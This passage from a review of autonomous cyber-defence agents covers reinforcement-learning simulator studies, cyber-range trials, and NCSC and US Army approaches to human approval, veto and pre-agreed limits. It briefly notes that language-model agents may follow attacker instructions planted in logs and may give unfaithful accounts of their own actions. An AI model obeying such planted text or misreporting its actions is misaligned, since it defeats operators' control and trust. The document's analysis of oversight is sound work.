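A network of thirteen machines is very small. In the Kitware experiments, reward shaping stopped protecting the chosen servers once the network grew to somewhere between 31 and 46 machines, so a rule that holds on thirteen machines may fail on several hundred.

### CAGE Challenge 4: users with work to lose

CAGE Challenge 4, the simulated scenario in which Silva tested his restore budgets, fixes several of these problems. Hemberg and colleagues describe eight security zones with 4 to 16 machines each, or 32 to 128 in total. Every action has its own duration, and an agent must finish one before starting another. A green agent on every machine either works locally or tries to use a service elsewhere. If it can't do so, the defender loses points, whether the defender or the attacker is responsible.

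That penalty can be used to measure harm to users, so a rule against such harm can be tested. In CAGE Challenge 2, the defender loses one point for each restore, regardless of whom it interrupts. In the newer scenario, it loses nothing for blocking traffic between two zones if nobody tries to cross, and loses more with each failed attempt. The defender therefore has a reason to block traffic when few users need the connection, and to reopen it afterwards.

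The rule still follows operational priorities. Penalties are higher in zones that matter to the current mission, so the same failed request counts for more from some users than from others. The green agents also choose actions at random, so a blocked emergency request would look like any other blocked request.

Green agents, which simulate users, can also give red a new foothold by opening a phishing email or visiting a compromised service. Cutting users off therefore also prevents some infections, and only the penalties for blocked work discourage the defender from doing it too often.

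### Adding isolation and patching to CybORG

Tholl, Rivest and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Production-Worthy Simulation for Autonomous Cyber Operations*, worked on the action list instead. The team, mostly at the Royal Military College of Canada, added three actions to CAGE Challenge 2:

- *Isolate* unplugs a machine from the network. Red can't attack to or from it, but keeps any access it already has.
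- *Unisolate* reconnects the machine, and red can then carry on from where it was.
- *Patch* makes a machine harder to break into. Each machine starts with a patch score of 0, and red's exploits and attempts to gain root access fail with a probability equal to that score. Patching adds 0.3, and each attempt by red takes away 0.35.

They removed the decoys, which they thought belonged in a permanent environment rather than in an agent's list of actions. They also removed Monitor, because the simulator already runs it after every step. This left six actions per machine, fewer than in the original.

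The defending agent, blue, loses 0.2 points for isolating a user computer, 0.4 for an enterprise server and 0.5 for an operational machine. The paper does not specify whether this applies once or at every step. Either way, blue is penalised far less for its own disruption than for that of the attacker, red. Blue loses 10 points when red uses its impact action on the operational server. If blue isolates that server, the impact action fails and blue loses 0.5, a twentieth as much, but the outage is much the same because nobody in the factory can reach the server. If the penalty applies only once, blue also has little reason to reconnect it.

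Tholl and colleagues also rescaled the reward:

new reward = 5 × (r + 13.1) / 13.1 − 2.5

Here r is the original reward, and −13.1 was the lowest reward that an agent acting at random received in 100,000 steps. A step with no losses now earns 2.5 points instead of 0. Because the formula shifts and scales every reward by the same amounts, the best policy for an episode of fixed length stays the same, as does the weight of a restore relative to an impact.

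Tholl and colleagues compared PPO with deep Q-learning (DQN), trying 162 combinations of settings for PPO and 486 for DQN in runs of 150 episodes. Over the last ten episodes, the best PPO version lost an average of 48.5 points per episode and the best DQN version lost 107.7. PPO clearly learned faster, but 150 episodes is a very short run, and they acknowledge that some agents may not have finished learning. After further tuning, PPO performed about equally well in the original and modified environments.

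This result shows that an agent can still learn when isolation and patching are available, but not whether it learned to use them well, because the study does not report how often the agent isolated machines or how long they stayed offline. The two sides also still take turns in the modified simulator, which Tholl and colleagues list among its unrealistic features.

### The British programme

In August 2024, Dstl and its contractors made a much bolder claim about Britain's Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence programme. They reported that an RL agent had defended a real network against a real attack at machine speed, and that agents had defended network layouts not used in their training. These two results came from different projects.

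The real network was a physical testbed with internet-connected sensors, a robot, servers and laptops. Its agent, the Virtual Incident Response Analyst, is meant to provide an initial response to attacks on systems with no security expert nearby. Its developers trained it on an abstract description of the network so that it could also be used on other systems. During the trial, the attacker opened a hidden control channel, scanned the network and tried to guess passwords. Each time, the agent blocked particular kinds of traffic instead of shutting machines down, and the programme rated all three responses as suitable.

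Blocking one kind of traffic is the sort of mild action that CAGE Challenge 2 lacks, so this result is encouraging for users. However, it consists of three example decisions, and the programme did not report the number of trials, the success rate or how many legitimate connections the agent blocked by mistake.

The tests on unfamiliar layouts took place in a simulator. The developers used the language model GPT-4 to generate 80 synthetic networks, which security specialists checked for realism, and set aside 20 for testing. Agents that had trained on more layouts did better on the unfamiliar ones. In another experiment, agents that moved from one nine-machine network to another won 93.5% of the time, compared with 94.4% for agents trained on the second network. In early results, agents that moved from a nine-machine network to a fifty-machine one won 88.4% of the time.

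The organisations that ran or paid for the work supplied all these figures and acknowledged that most of the work took place in simulators. They planned to put at least three of their designs on virtual networks or test rigs within a year, with a final demonstration in February 2025. Such a trial would be useful evidence about users only if it counted interruptions as well as attacks stopped.

### From alerts in a simulator to 37 virtual machines

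A group at KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Sweden has gone further towards measuring both. Its work began in simulation in 2023, when Nyberg and Johnson, in *Learning automated defense strategies using graph-based cyber attack simulations*, trained a defender on intrusion alerts that could be false or missing. The simulator used an *attack graph*, a map of the steps an attacker can take and which further steps each one makes possible. The defender could block steps by switching on defences, but it lost one point per turn for each defence left on, to represent downtime.

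Nyberg and Johnson tested RL agents under 15 combinations of false-alert and missed-alert rates. The agents lost 50 points per episode on average, compared with 73 for a "tripwire" that switched on a defence whenever a relevant alert appeared, and 72 for random choices. However, Nyberg and Johnson trained a separate agent for each combination, so each agent had learned how far to trust alerts at the same error rates it was tested on. An agent on a live network would not have that advantage.

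The agents also lost their advantage on larger attack graphs, doing worse than the tripwire when there were 40 or more attack steps. One reason is that the defender could not switch a defence off again and chose actions at random according to its policy's probabilities. In a long enough episode, it could end up switching on every defence even if the attacker did nothing. Choosing only the most likely action would reduce this risk, as Nyberg and Johnson suggest, but a defender on a real network also needs a way to undo its mistakes.

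They left the move to a real computer network for later work. In 2026, Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues, in *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*, reported a test on 37 virtual machines running Windows and Linux. The network, which tracks aircraft-style maintenance, spare parts and salaries, ran on a platform that the Swedish Defence Research Agency uses for exercises. The procedure had four main parts:

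1. The researchers described the network in a modelling language and trained agents in a simulator built from that description.
2. On the virtual machines, programs acting as employees did ordinary work, while an automated attacker called Lore tried to reach its targets for two hours.
3. Standard monitoring software turned logs into alerts, and an interface translated these into the form that the agent knew from training.
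4. The agent could power a machine off or cut its traffic to other parts of the network, and lost points for reduced availability as well as for successful attacks.

One RL agent kept Lore from completing its attack and consistently had a lower total cost than a hand-written set of rules. The rules also blocked Lore, but they reacted to every alert and so took far more of the network out of use. Five people with experience of analysing logs did the same task and had the lowest costs. Nyberg and colleagues attribute this to how people handled false alarms, and conclude that the approach needs a lot more work before anyone can use it in practice.

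This is much better evidence about the effect on users than a CAGE score, because the defender had to deal with imperfect alerts from real software while simulated employees worked. Stopping the attack is also a poor measure on its own, since the rules and the RL agent both stopped it but reduced availability by very different amounts.

### How much skill agents lose

Measuring how much skill an agent loses when it leaves the simulator requires that agent's scores before and after the move. Comparing defenders on the same virtual machines does not provide this, and most of the available before-and-after scores are for attacking agents.

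*Crossing the Cyber Divide* (2026) moved attack agents between simulators by translating the observations and actions of one into those of another. Where the simulators were closely matched, the agents performed as well as before. In a harder case, agents that won 60.5% of the time in their original simulator won 45.2% in the new one. On virtual machines, the transferred agents behaved much like agents trained for that setting, with a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.085. This divergence measures the difference between two sets of probabilities and is 0 when they are identical. Similar behaviour does not guarantee similar results, because a single different action at a critical moment can decide whether an attack succeeds.

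Li (2023), in *Unified Emulation-Simulation Training Environment for Autonomous Cyber Agents*, reports no loss in performance when agents trained in a simulator were moved to a network of virtual machines. The system, from Canada's defence research agency, runs attacks on the virtual machines and automatically builds the simulator from the results. Because the agents were tested on the same network used to build the simulator, the result provides little evidence about other networks.

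*FOE-Dreamer* (Du and Kiekintveld, 2026) cites the original CybORG report as finding that agents trained in simulation succeeded 66% of the time on the matching virtual network. Without their success rate in the simulator, this figure does not show how much performance dropped.

None of these figures measures harm to users. An attack agent fails if it does not reach its target, but a defender can succeed against the attacker and still do worse than in simulation because it interrupts more users.

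### Training without a separate simulator

Du and Kiekintveld tried to avoid the gap between simulated and real networks by training a defender directly on eight virtual machines. They call this an operational network, but they define that as an emulated network without real attackers or employees. Software called GHOSTS imitates users who browse websites, log in to servers, query databases and copy files.

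The paper's example shows why these users matter. An administrator's routine health check scans the network and looks exactly like an attacker exploring it. A backup opens a connection to a server just as the intruder does. Isolating the public web server early stops the attack but disconnects everyone using the site, while waiting may let the intruder reach the database.

The defender makes a decision every five seconds. It can isolate or reboot a machine, collect more detailed logs, place a decoy or do nothing. An episode lasts 100 decisions, or a little over eight minutes. Three days of training on one copy of the network therefore allows about 500 episodes, far fewer than standard RL methods usually need.

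To learn from so little experience, the agent builds a *world model*, a neural network that predicts how the computer network will respond. The agent acts on the virtual machines, records what happens and uses the records to improve the world model, then trains on the model's predictions before acting again. The model separately represents the effects of the defender's actions, ordinary user activity and the type of attacker. This should help the agent avoid attributing an attack to a user, or attributing a change in traffic to its own last action when the change would have happened anyway.

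The agent lost about half as many points per episode as two standard algorithms, Rainbow and IQN, given the same computing budget. It faced two scripted attackers, one that withdrew from a machine at the first sign of a decoy and one that carried on if the prize was large enough. Removing either the separate treatment of users or the model of the attacker worsened its results.

Du and Kiekintveld included harm to users in training by deducting points from the reward for isolating machines with active sessions and for reboots that disconnect people. But the total also counts the attacker's progress, so halving it does not by itself show that fewer users lost their connections. The world model is also a kind of simulator, and it can learn only from what happens during training. If payroll runs once a month and training lasts three days, the agent may never practise on payroll day, when an interruption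 would matter most.

### Which barriers have moved since 2023

The 2023 roadmap set out six requirements for a trustworthy system. The agent must adapt to new threats, keep records that people can audit, accept redirection or shutdown, show operators what is happening, resist theft and tampering, and work on networks that differ from its training environment.

Researchers have made the most progress on networks that change size. In 2023, Lohn and colleagues wrote that it was unclear how to add a device to the network an agent defends, because the size of the agent's neural network fixed the number of machines before training. The 2026 KTH agents avoid this by representing the defended network as a set of objects and the relations between them, so machines can be added or removed without retraining. Tests have also grown larger. Nyberg and colleagues found that earlier studies that trained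 and tested RL defenders on emulated networks all used fewer than ten machines. Even so, *The MAL Simulator* (2026), which describes the simulator the KTH group used for training, says that a proper evaluation on an emulated network would be a major piece of work with little precedent.

Progress on attackers is slower. Lohn and colleagues noted that the CAGE designers had written simple attack scripts by hand, and Du and Kiekintveld still used two scripts. Lore is less predictable because it combines machine learning with hand-written rules, but it does not retrain against the defender. Hemberg and colleagues evolved attackers that do adapt, but only in simulation.

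These tests have hardly examined protection against tampering. Du and Kiekintveld explicitly exclude attacks on the agent itself, such as corrupting what it learns. An attacker who could do that might get the agent to break a rule about users on the attacker's behalf.

The remaining step is to test agents on a real network. Oesch and colleagues reported in 2024 that CASTLE, a programme run by the US military research agency DARPA, required its developers to show that their agents worked on part of an existing network. They also warned that an agent that succeeded there would still not be easy to move to another organisation, where the layout, available data and priorities could differ.

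### Rules and explanations outside simulation

Five methods have results only from simulation: the solver that Dutta and colleagues placed before each action, Hsain and Almuhammadi's shield, Silva's budgets, O'Driscoll and colleagues' adjustable weights, and the Kitware policy mixture. None of the emulation tests above includes any of these methods. The only kind of rule in those tests is the weakest, a penalty for disruption that the agent may accept whenever it expects to gain more elsewhere.

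There is slightly more evidence for explanations. Phan and Bauschert tested DeepXplain on six virtual machines with real operating systems, so its explanations have at least worked on real logs. But this was a first result from the method's designers, no analysts took part, and none of the emulation studies above repeated it. Claypoole and colleagues' count of unnecessary restores would be a good result to try to repeat on a test network. The count requires knowing which machines the attacker really controls, and researchers can get that from the attacker's own records.

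A rule for one particular machine would need some extra work on the KTH network, because the agents see each machine's type and how it relates to others, but not its name. This lets them handle new machines, but two servers of the same type look identical to them until something happens to one and not the other. If one handles emergency calls and the other stores old invoices, a designer would have to add that fact to the description of the network, or put the rule in a separate program that checks the target of each action. Running the same two-hour attack with and without the rule would show how much it protects the callers and how much it helps the attacker.

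## What agents are allowed to do on live networks

Most agents now entering service on live networks use large language models, the technology behind chatbots, rather than small RL policies like those in the simulator studies. Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues, in *The Cyber Defense Review*, focus on these agents because they are the most common kind of autonomous system. Joint guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre and other agencies also deals mainly with them. A developer trains the model on huge amounts of text. The defender then describes a goal in words and connects the model to tools, such as a log search or firewall controls.

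An RL policy in CAGE Challenge 2 picks from a fixed list of actions, so a designer can mask the forbidden ones. A language model writes commands and could stop a service with countless different ones, so masking works only if the agent has a short list of tools and no general command line. Defenders usually can't use reward shaping because they don't train the model. Policy shaping needs a probability for each action, which free text doesn't provide.

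Rules are now easiest to put in an agent's written instructions, but they are also weakest there, because the model may ignore them or follow contrary instructions that an attacker has planted in a log. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned in August 2026 against relying only on safeguards inside the model. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, it recommended giving each agent its own identity and only the credentials its task requires, blocking network connections by default where possible, and keeping a way to halt the agent immediately. These limits hold whatever the model writes, unless it finds a way around them. They also matter for outsiders because, unlike the CAGE defender, an agent with a command line and an internet connection can attack them.

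Unlike a CAGE agent, which can't tell whether anyone depends on a machine, a language model can learn from a maintenance ticket that a server handles emergency calls. An operator can therefore give it a rule about those callers, but it is less certain that the model will follow the rule. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) notes that generative AI lacks clear behavioural guarantees.

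A language model may give a plausible but unfaithful account of its own action. Its commands are better evidence of what it did, and an auditor can count unnecessary restores from them just as Claypoole and colleagues did. Escalation differs least between language-model and reinforcement-learning agents, because a gate outside the agent works for both and analysts face the same false alarms with the same limited time.

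### The NCSC's test for a low-risk action

In September 2026 the NCSC published *One does not simply defend agentically*, advice on agents that defend networks by Dave Chismon, its chief technology officer for architecture. He starts from security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that attackers' problems are technical and defenders' problems are political. An attacker needs a working exploit, while a defender who wants to change a live system has to convince its owners that the change won't break anything. ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense* reports that even a monitoring team takes a long time to set up, because people have to agree on policies and legal questions before any data leaves the live systems.

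Chismon concludes that AI-enabled attacks may grow faster than automated defence, so he proposes estimating how risky each defensive action is and automating the least risky first. These actions often advise a human and don't affect a system directly.

The framework has five factors, which Donald McFarlane, a board member of the security company Xcape, lists in Global Security Mag's *"AI set to help cyber attackers more than defenders", UK official warns*. They are potency, scope, criticality, rollout confidence and recoverability. In their ordinary senses, these words cover how strongly an action changes a system, how much it touches, how important those things are, how likely the change is to go as planned, and how easily someone can undo it. The ratings below are illustrative and not the NCSC's:

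| | Advise an analyst to isolate a laptop | Block one known malicious domain for all staff | Wipe and reinstall the authentication server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potency | None directly | Moderate | High |
| Scope | One analyst | The whole organisation | Everyone who logs in |
| Criticality | None directly | Low, unless an important service uses the domain | High |
| Rollout confidence | High | Depends on knowing who connects to it | Low without a rehearsal on a copy |
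| Recoverability | The analyst can ignore it | Minutes | Hours, and recent changes may be lost |

The agent could start giving the advice straight away because a person still has to act on it, although a busy analyst may do so without checking. The reinstallation should stay with people. The domain block is broad, but it is mild and easy to undo. If an organisation averaged the five ratings, quick recovery would offset the one rating that shows a hospital's prescription system using the domain, and the organisation could miss a serious problem.

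The same action can also vary in scope. The NCSC is planning Cyber Shield, a national system of defensive agents, and CPO Magazine reports that its announced functions include automated workflows to block known malicious domains and networks across the country. If a legitimate domain or network were listed by mistake, every organisation that used it would lose access at once.

The ratings are only as reliable as the facts behind them, and Chismon presents this as an open research problem. He wants a deterministic proof that a "low-risk" action really is low-risk, one that gives the same answer every time and does not depend on a model's judgement. ITPro gives two of his examples. The first is whether AI could help analyse traffic logs to show conclusively that an organisation knows every route by which clients connect. The second is whether AI could take a program apart and establish every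 network call it could ever make.

Logs alone can't fully show whether blocking a domain would disrupt legitimate use. If ninety days of records contain no legitimate connection to the domain, the block looks safe, but a tax program that connects once a year may still need it. Analysing the program could reveal that connection in advance. However, many programs read addresses from a settings file or receive them from another computer while running, so the analysis may show only that the program could contact almost any address. The solver in Dutta and colleagues' design had the same limitation, since its proofs were only as reliable as the monitoring data.

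A language model is probably more useful here for writing the search than for interpreting the logs itself. If it writes a query that ordinary database software then runs on the logs, a person can check the query, and the answer no longer depends on the model's reading of thousands of lines. An organisation that knew every connection a server needs could also block all the others before an attack, which would reduce the need for quick reactions. This is the automated hardening that Chismon hopes for.

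The framework's rule is operational because it estimates the risk to an organisation's systems. It protects people if whoever rates criticality takes them into account. Recoverability is a particularly poor guide to harm, because an operator can reverse a firewall change within a minute but can't undo the harm from an emergency call that failed during that minute.

In November 2026, the NCSC said it expected agents to eventually become the best defence against automated attacks, but told organisations to put basic security first while such programmes mature, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*.

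### US Army Cyber Command

The US Army has moved further towards letting agents act, although it has not yet decided what they may do. Army Cyber Command set up Task Force Lexington in April 2026 to build agents for particular jobs. The first jobs included data engineer and exploitation analyst, a specialist who works out how to get into target networks. By October the task force had mapped out a whole Cyber Protection Team of agents. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who leads the command, told a conference on 12 October that all work currently has "a human in the loop" (MeriTalk, 2026).

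The agents first trained and worked in a sandbox, an isolated copy of a working environment, and the command gradually let them into the Army's part of the military network. Eubank treats each agent like a new human operator who may do only basic tasks, according to a DefenseScoop report relayed by The Vanguard USA. People check its work and retrain it before it moves on, and the command plans to reduce the guardrails step by step. Eubank added that, so far, no agent had strayed.

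Eubank also told the conference that each team of agents checks in with its human team daily. A daily check can correct patterns in an agent's behaviour, but it can't stop a bad action between checks. His remarks do not establish whether "in the loop" means that a person approves every action beforehand.

He also gave no error rate that an agent must reach before its limits are loosened. A clean record is weaker evidence than it seems. An agent that completes 300 independent, comparable actions without a harmful mistake could still have a true error rate as high as 1% (at the usual 95% confidence level). At 1,000 actions a day, that would mean about ten harmful mistakes. Success at one task may also reveal little about another, so 300 successful log searches would show very little about whether the agent can be trusted to isolate a server.

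Project Griffin is the Army's attempt to move from detection to response. Brandon Pugh, the Army's principal cyber advisor, described its first part as autonomous response, either within limits a human operator prescribes or in conjunction with the operator. The Army chose Amazon Web Services and World Wide Technology for a pilot worth a combined $2.6 million, according to ExecutiveGov's *Army Taps AWS, WWT for Project Griffin, AI Cyber Pilot*. The article does not list the actions the agents may take. Days earlier, Eubank had said the open question was whether people were ready to let an agent act.

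The Army is more specific about what the agents must be able to do than about what they may do. They must be able to change firewalls, patch vulnerabilities and tell real threats from false alarms, and they must keep an automatic audit trail. SC Media's *Army seeks AI agents for cyber defense amid evolving threats* adds that human operators will have a master kill switch and an undo function. The switch stops further actions but doesn't reverse earlier ones, so a wrongly isolated server stays isolated. Undo can restore a firewall setting, but undoing a patch reopens the vulnerability.

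Griffin would build on Panoptic Junction, the Army's AI monitoring platform. FedTech's *TechNet Augusta* (2025) gave the prototype's success rate at detecting malicious activity as 87%, and Pugh now puts it at roughly 90%. Neither figure comes with a false-positive rate, so nobody outside the Army can estimate how often an agent acting on these detections would interrupt soldiers' ordinary work.

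Other US agencies may already allow more. The company Wraithwatch claims it won a $30 million contract to deploy agents in several of them, according to *Cyberdefense company to leverage AI tools for U.S. federal agencies* (Daigle, 2026). The system is intended to apply defensive measures "at machine speed". The company's claim does not specify which measures need a person's approval.

### EthosSecOps

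Neither the NCSC nor the Army has published results on how human control works in practice. A paper by engineers at AT&T and two other companies claims to have some. Gurajapu, Anumolu and colleagues (2025), in *Ethical and Trustworthy Autonomous Agents in Network SecOps*, describe a system called EthosSecOps, which they say they implemented in a telecom environment that combines private and public cloud computers. It works as follows:

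1. A neural network examines network data and raises an alert if it detects an intrusion.
2. Two feature-attribution methods, SHAP and LIME, explain the alert.
3. The system writes the time, decision, explanation and any human override to a blockchain.
4. An analyst sees the alert and explanation on a dashboard, and can approve the response, change it or cancel it.

The neural network is a trained detector, not an RL agent or a language model. The "ethical" part consists of procedures for transparency, audit and human override. The paper does not specify any action that the system must never take against a subscriber.

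A blockchain makes tampering detectable because each block of records contains a fingerprint of the previous block. Changing an old record changes its block's fingerprint, which then no longer matches the copy in the next block. This would help an auditor who suspected a company of rewriting its logs after an outage. However, if SHAP misidentifies the reason for an alert, the blockchain preserves the mistake, because it does not ensure that records are correct when they are added.

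Gurajapu and colleagues report these results:

| Measure | Automated baseline | EthosSecOps |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcement accuracy | 84.0% | 99.0% |
| Time to produce an explanation | – | 10.5 ± 2.1 ms |
| Time to write to the blockchain | – | 45 ± 5 ms |
| Analyst override time | – | 18 ± 3 ms |
| Operator trust, from 1 to 5 | 2.7 | 4.3 |

The abstract instead reports an "attack mitigation accuracy" of 95% and explanations within 10 milliseconds. The paper defines neither accuracy measure, so it is unclear whether the 95% and the 99% measure the same thing. The average explanation took longer than 10 milliseconds. If the ± is a standard deviation and the times follow a bell curve, about three in five explanations exceeded that limit.

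The override time of 18 milliseconds must be the time the software takes to process the analyst's command, because people need roughly a fifth of a second just to react to something on a screen. The paper also claims that human involvement prevented all wrongful enforcement caused by false alarms. To do that, the system must have waited for a person, but the 55 milliseconds of added delay reported in the paper doesn't include that wait. The results therefore don't support the claim that the system combines full human control with a response in under a second.

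The gain of 15 percentage points is just as hard to interpret, because Gurajapu and colleagues do not describe the baseline, the dataset, or the number of attacks or analysts. The improvement might come entirely from people correcting the detector. They also name TreeSHAP, a method for explaining decision-tree models, as their explanation method, but do not explain how they applied it to a neural network.

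The venue adds little assurance. The four-page paper appeared in *Frontiers in Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence*, a journal of the Al-Kindi Centre for Research and Development, five days after acceptance. Two of its references have identifiers that look like placeholders, one of them ending in 1234567. At most, the figures support the claim that software can attach an explanation and a tamper-evident record to an alert in less than a tenth of a second. The paper doesn't report whether analysts' trust matched how often the system was right, so the rise in trust is not evidence of better decisions.

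### Approval, veto or limits agreed in advance

The common labels for human control don't specify when a person can intervene. Heaton (2026), in *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own*, lists three levels from the NCSC's August advice: "human-in-the-loop", "human-on-the-loop" and "human-out-of-the-loop". In Heaton's summary, "human-on-the-loop" seems to cover agents that need approval for each step, while other writers use it for a supervisor who can only object. It is clearer to ask when a person can stop an action.

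Suppose an intruder's script lands on an office laptop and will reach a database in 60 seconds. The agent detects the script after 5 seconds and takes 2 seconds to isolate the laptop. An analyst takes 5 minutes to reach the alert and decide, and reversing a mistake takes another 2 seconds.

| Form of control | Laptop isolated after | If the attack is real | If it is a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
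| Approval before each action | 307 seconds | Intruder reaches the database | Nobody is interrupted |
| Veto, with a 30-second wait | 37 seconds | Database is safe | User is offline for 4½ minutes |
| Limits agreed in advance | 7 seconds | Database is safe | User is offline for 5 minutes |

If the intruder needed an hour instead, requiring approval would also save the database. It would then be the best of the three options, because it is the only one that never interrupts the user by mistake. Much of the dispute is therefore about how fast attacks happen.

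The NCSC's case for Cyber Shield is that attackers could soon "move at machine speed", as The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation* reports. MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026) rejects fighting AI with AI, and points out that WannaCry, the fastest-spreading ransomware in history, spread between networks by itself and reached between 3 and 16 million computers without any AI agent. This is good evidence that machine-speed attacks are not new, but a weaker argument for having humans approve every action, since no analyst could have approved isolations fast enough to keep up with WannaCry. The better argument for patience is that many automated attacks rely on weaknesses that defenders can fix beforehand. The NCSC found that tools such as ARTEX mostly exploit leaked or default passwords, badly configured systems and similar flaws, which don't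 have to be fixed within seconds.

The case for requiring human approval is strongest where a mistake can hurt someone. Rik Ferguson of the security company Forescout, quoted in Professional Security's *Cyber Shield comments*, expects defence at human speed to struggle, but also warns that a wrong defensive action in a medical or industrial system can be as disruptive as the attack. Approval prevents that harm only if analysts have time to think about each request, and with a long queue they may approve requests out of habit.

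A veto depends on somebody reviewing the agent's proposals in time. If an agent proposes 60 actions an hour and an analyst needs five minutes to assess each one, the analyst can review only 12. The other 48 go ahead because nobody objected, so the organisation has automated four fifths of the decisions without choosing which ones. A veto works much better when proposals are rare, or when the agent defaults to a milder action after the waiting period, such as blocking one connection while the larger decision is pending.

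Agreeing limits in advance lets people decide what an agent may do when they are under less pressure. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, another security company, recommends in Global Security Mag that organisations approve classes of low-risk, reversible actions beforehand. Each system would have a clear owner, a deterministic check would run before the change, and the team would have tested how to reverse it. A person would still have to approve anything with a broad or uncertain impact. Griffin's "prescribed parameters" seem to describe a similar approach.

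This shortens the queue but doesn't eliminate it. If 50 of the 60 hourly proposals fell within the limits, the analyst would still have ten to review each hour, which would take 50 minutes. In the standard queueing model, each of those ten would wait half an hour on average for an answer. The limits also go out of date. A server that handled only test data in March may handle patient records by June, and an agent still using the March limits could isolate it within seconds.

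McFarlane argues that an operator who gives an agent excessive authority and too little supervision should answer for negligent deployment. Negligence is easier to judge from limits set in advance than from a missed veto, because someone signed the limits. But the people who sign usually represent the organisation. Patients and emergency callers bear some of the risk when an agent wrongly isolates a system, and they have no say in whether isolation counts as low-risk. Limits that affect them therefore need review by someone whose job is to represent their interests.
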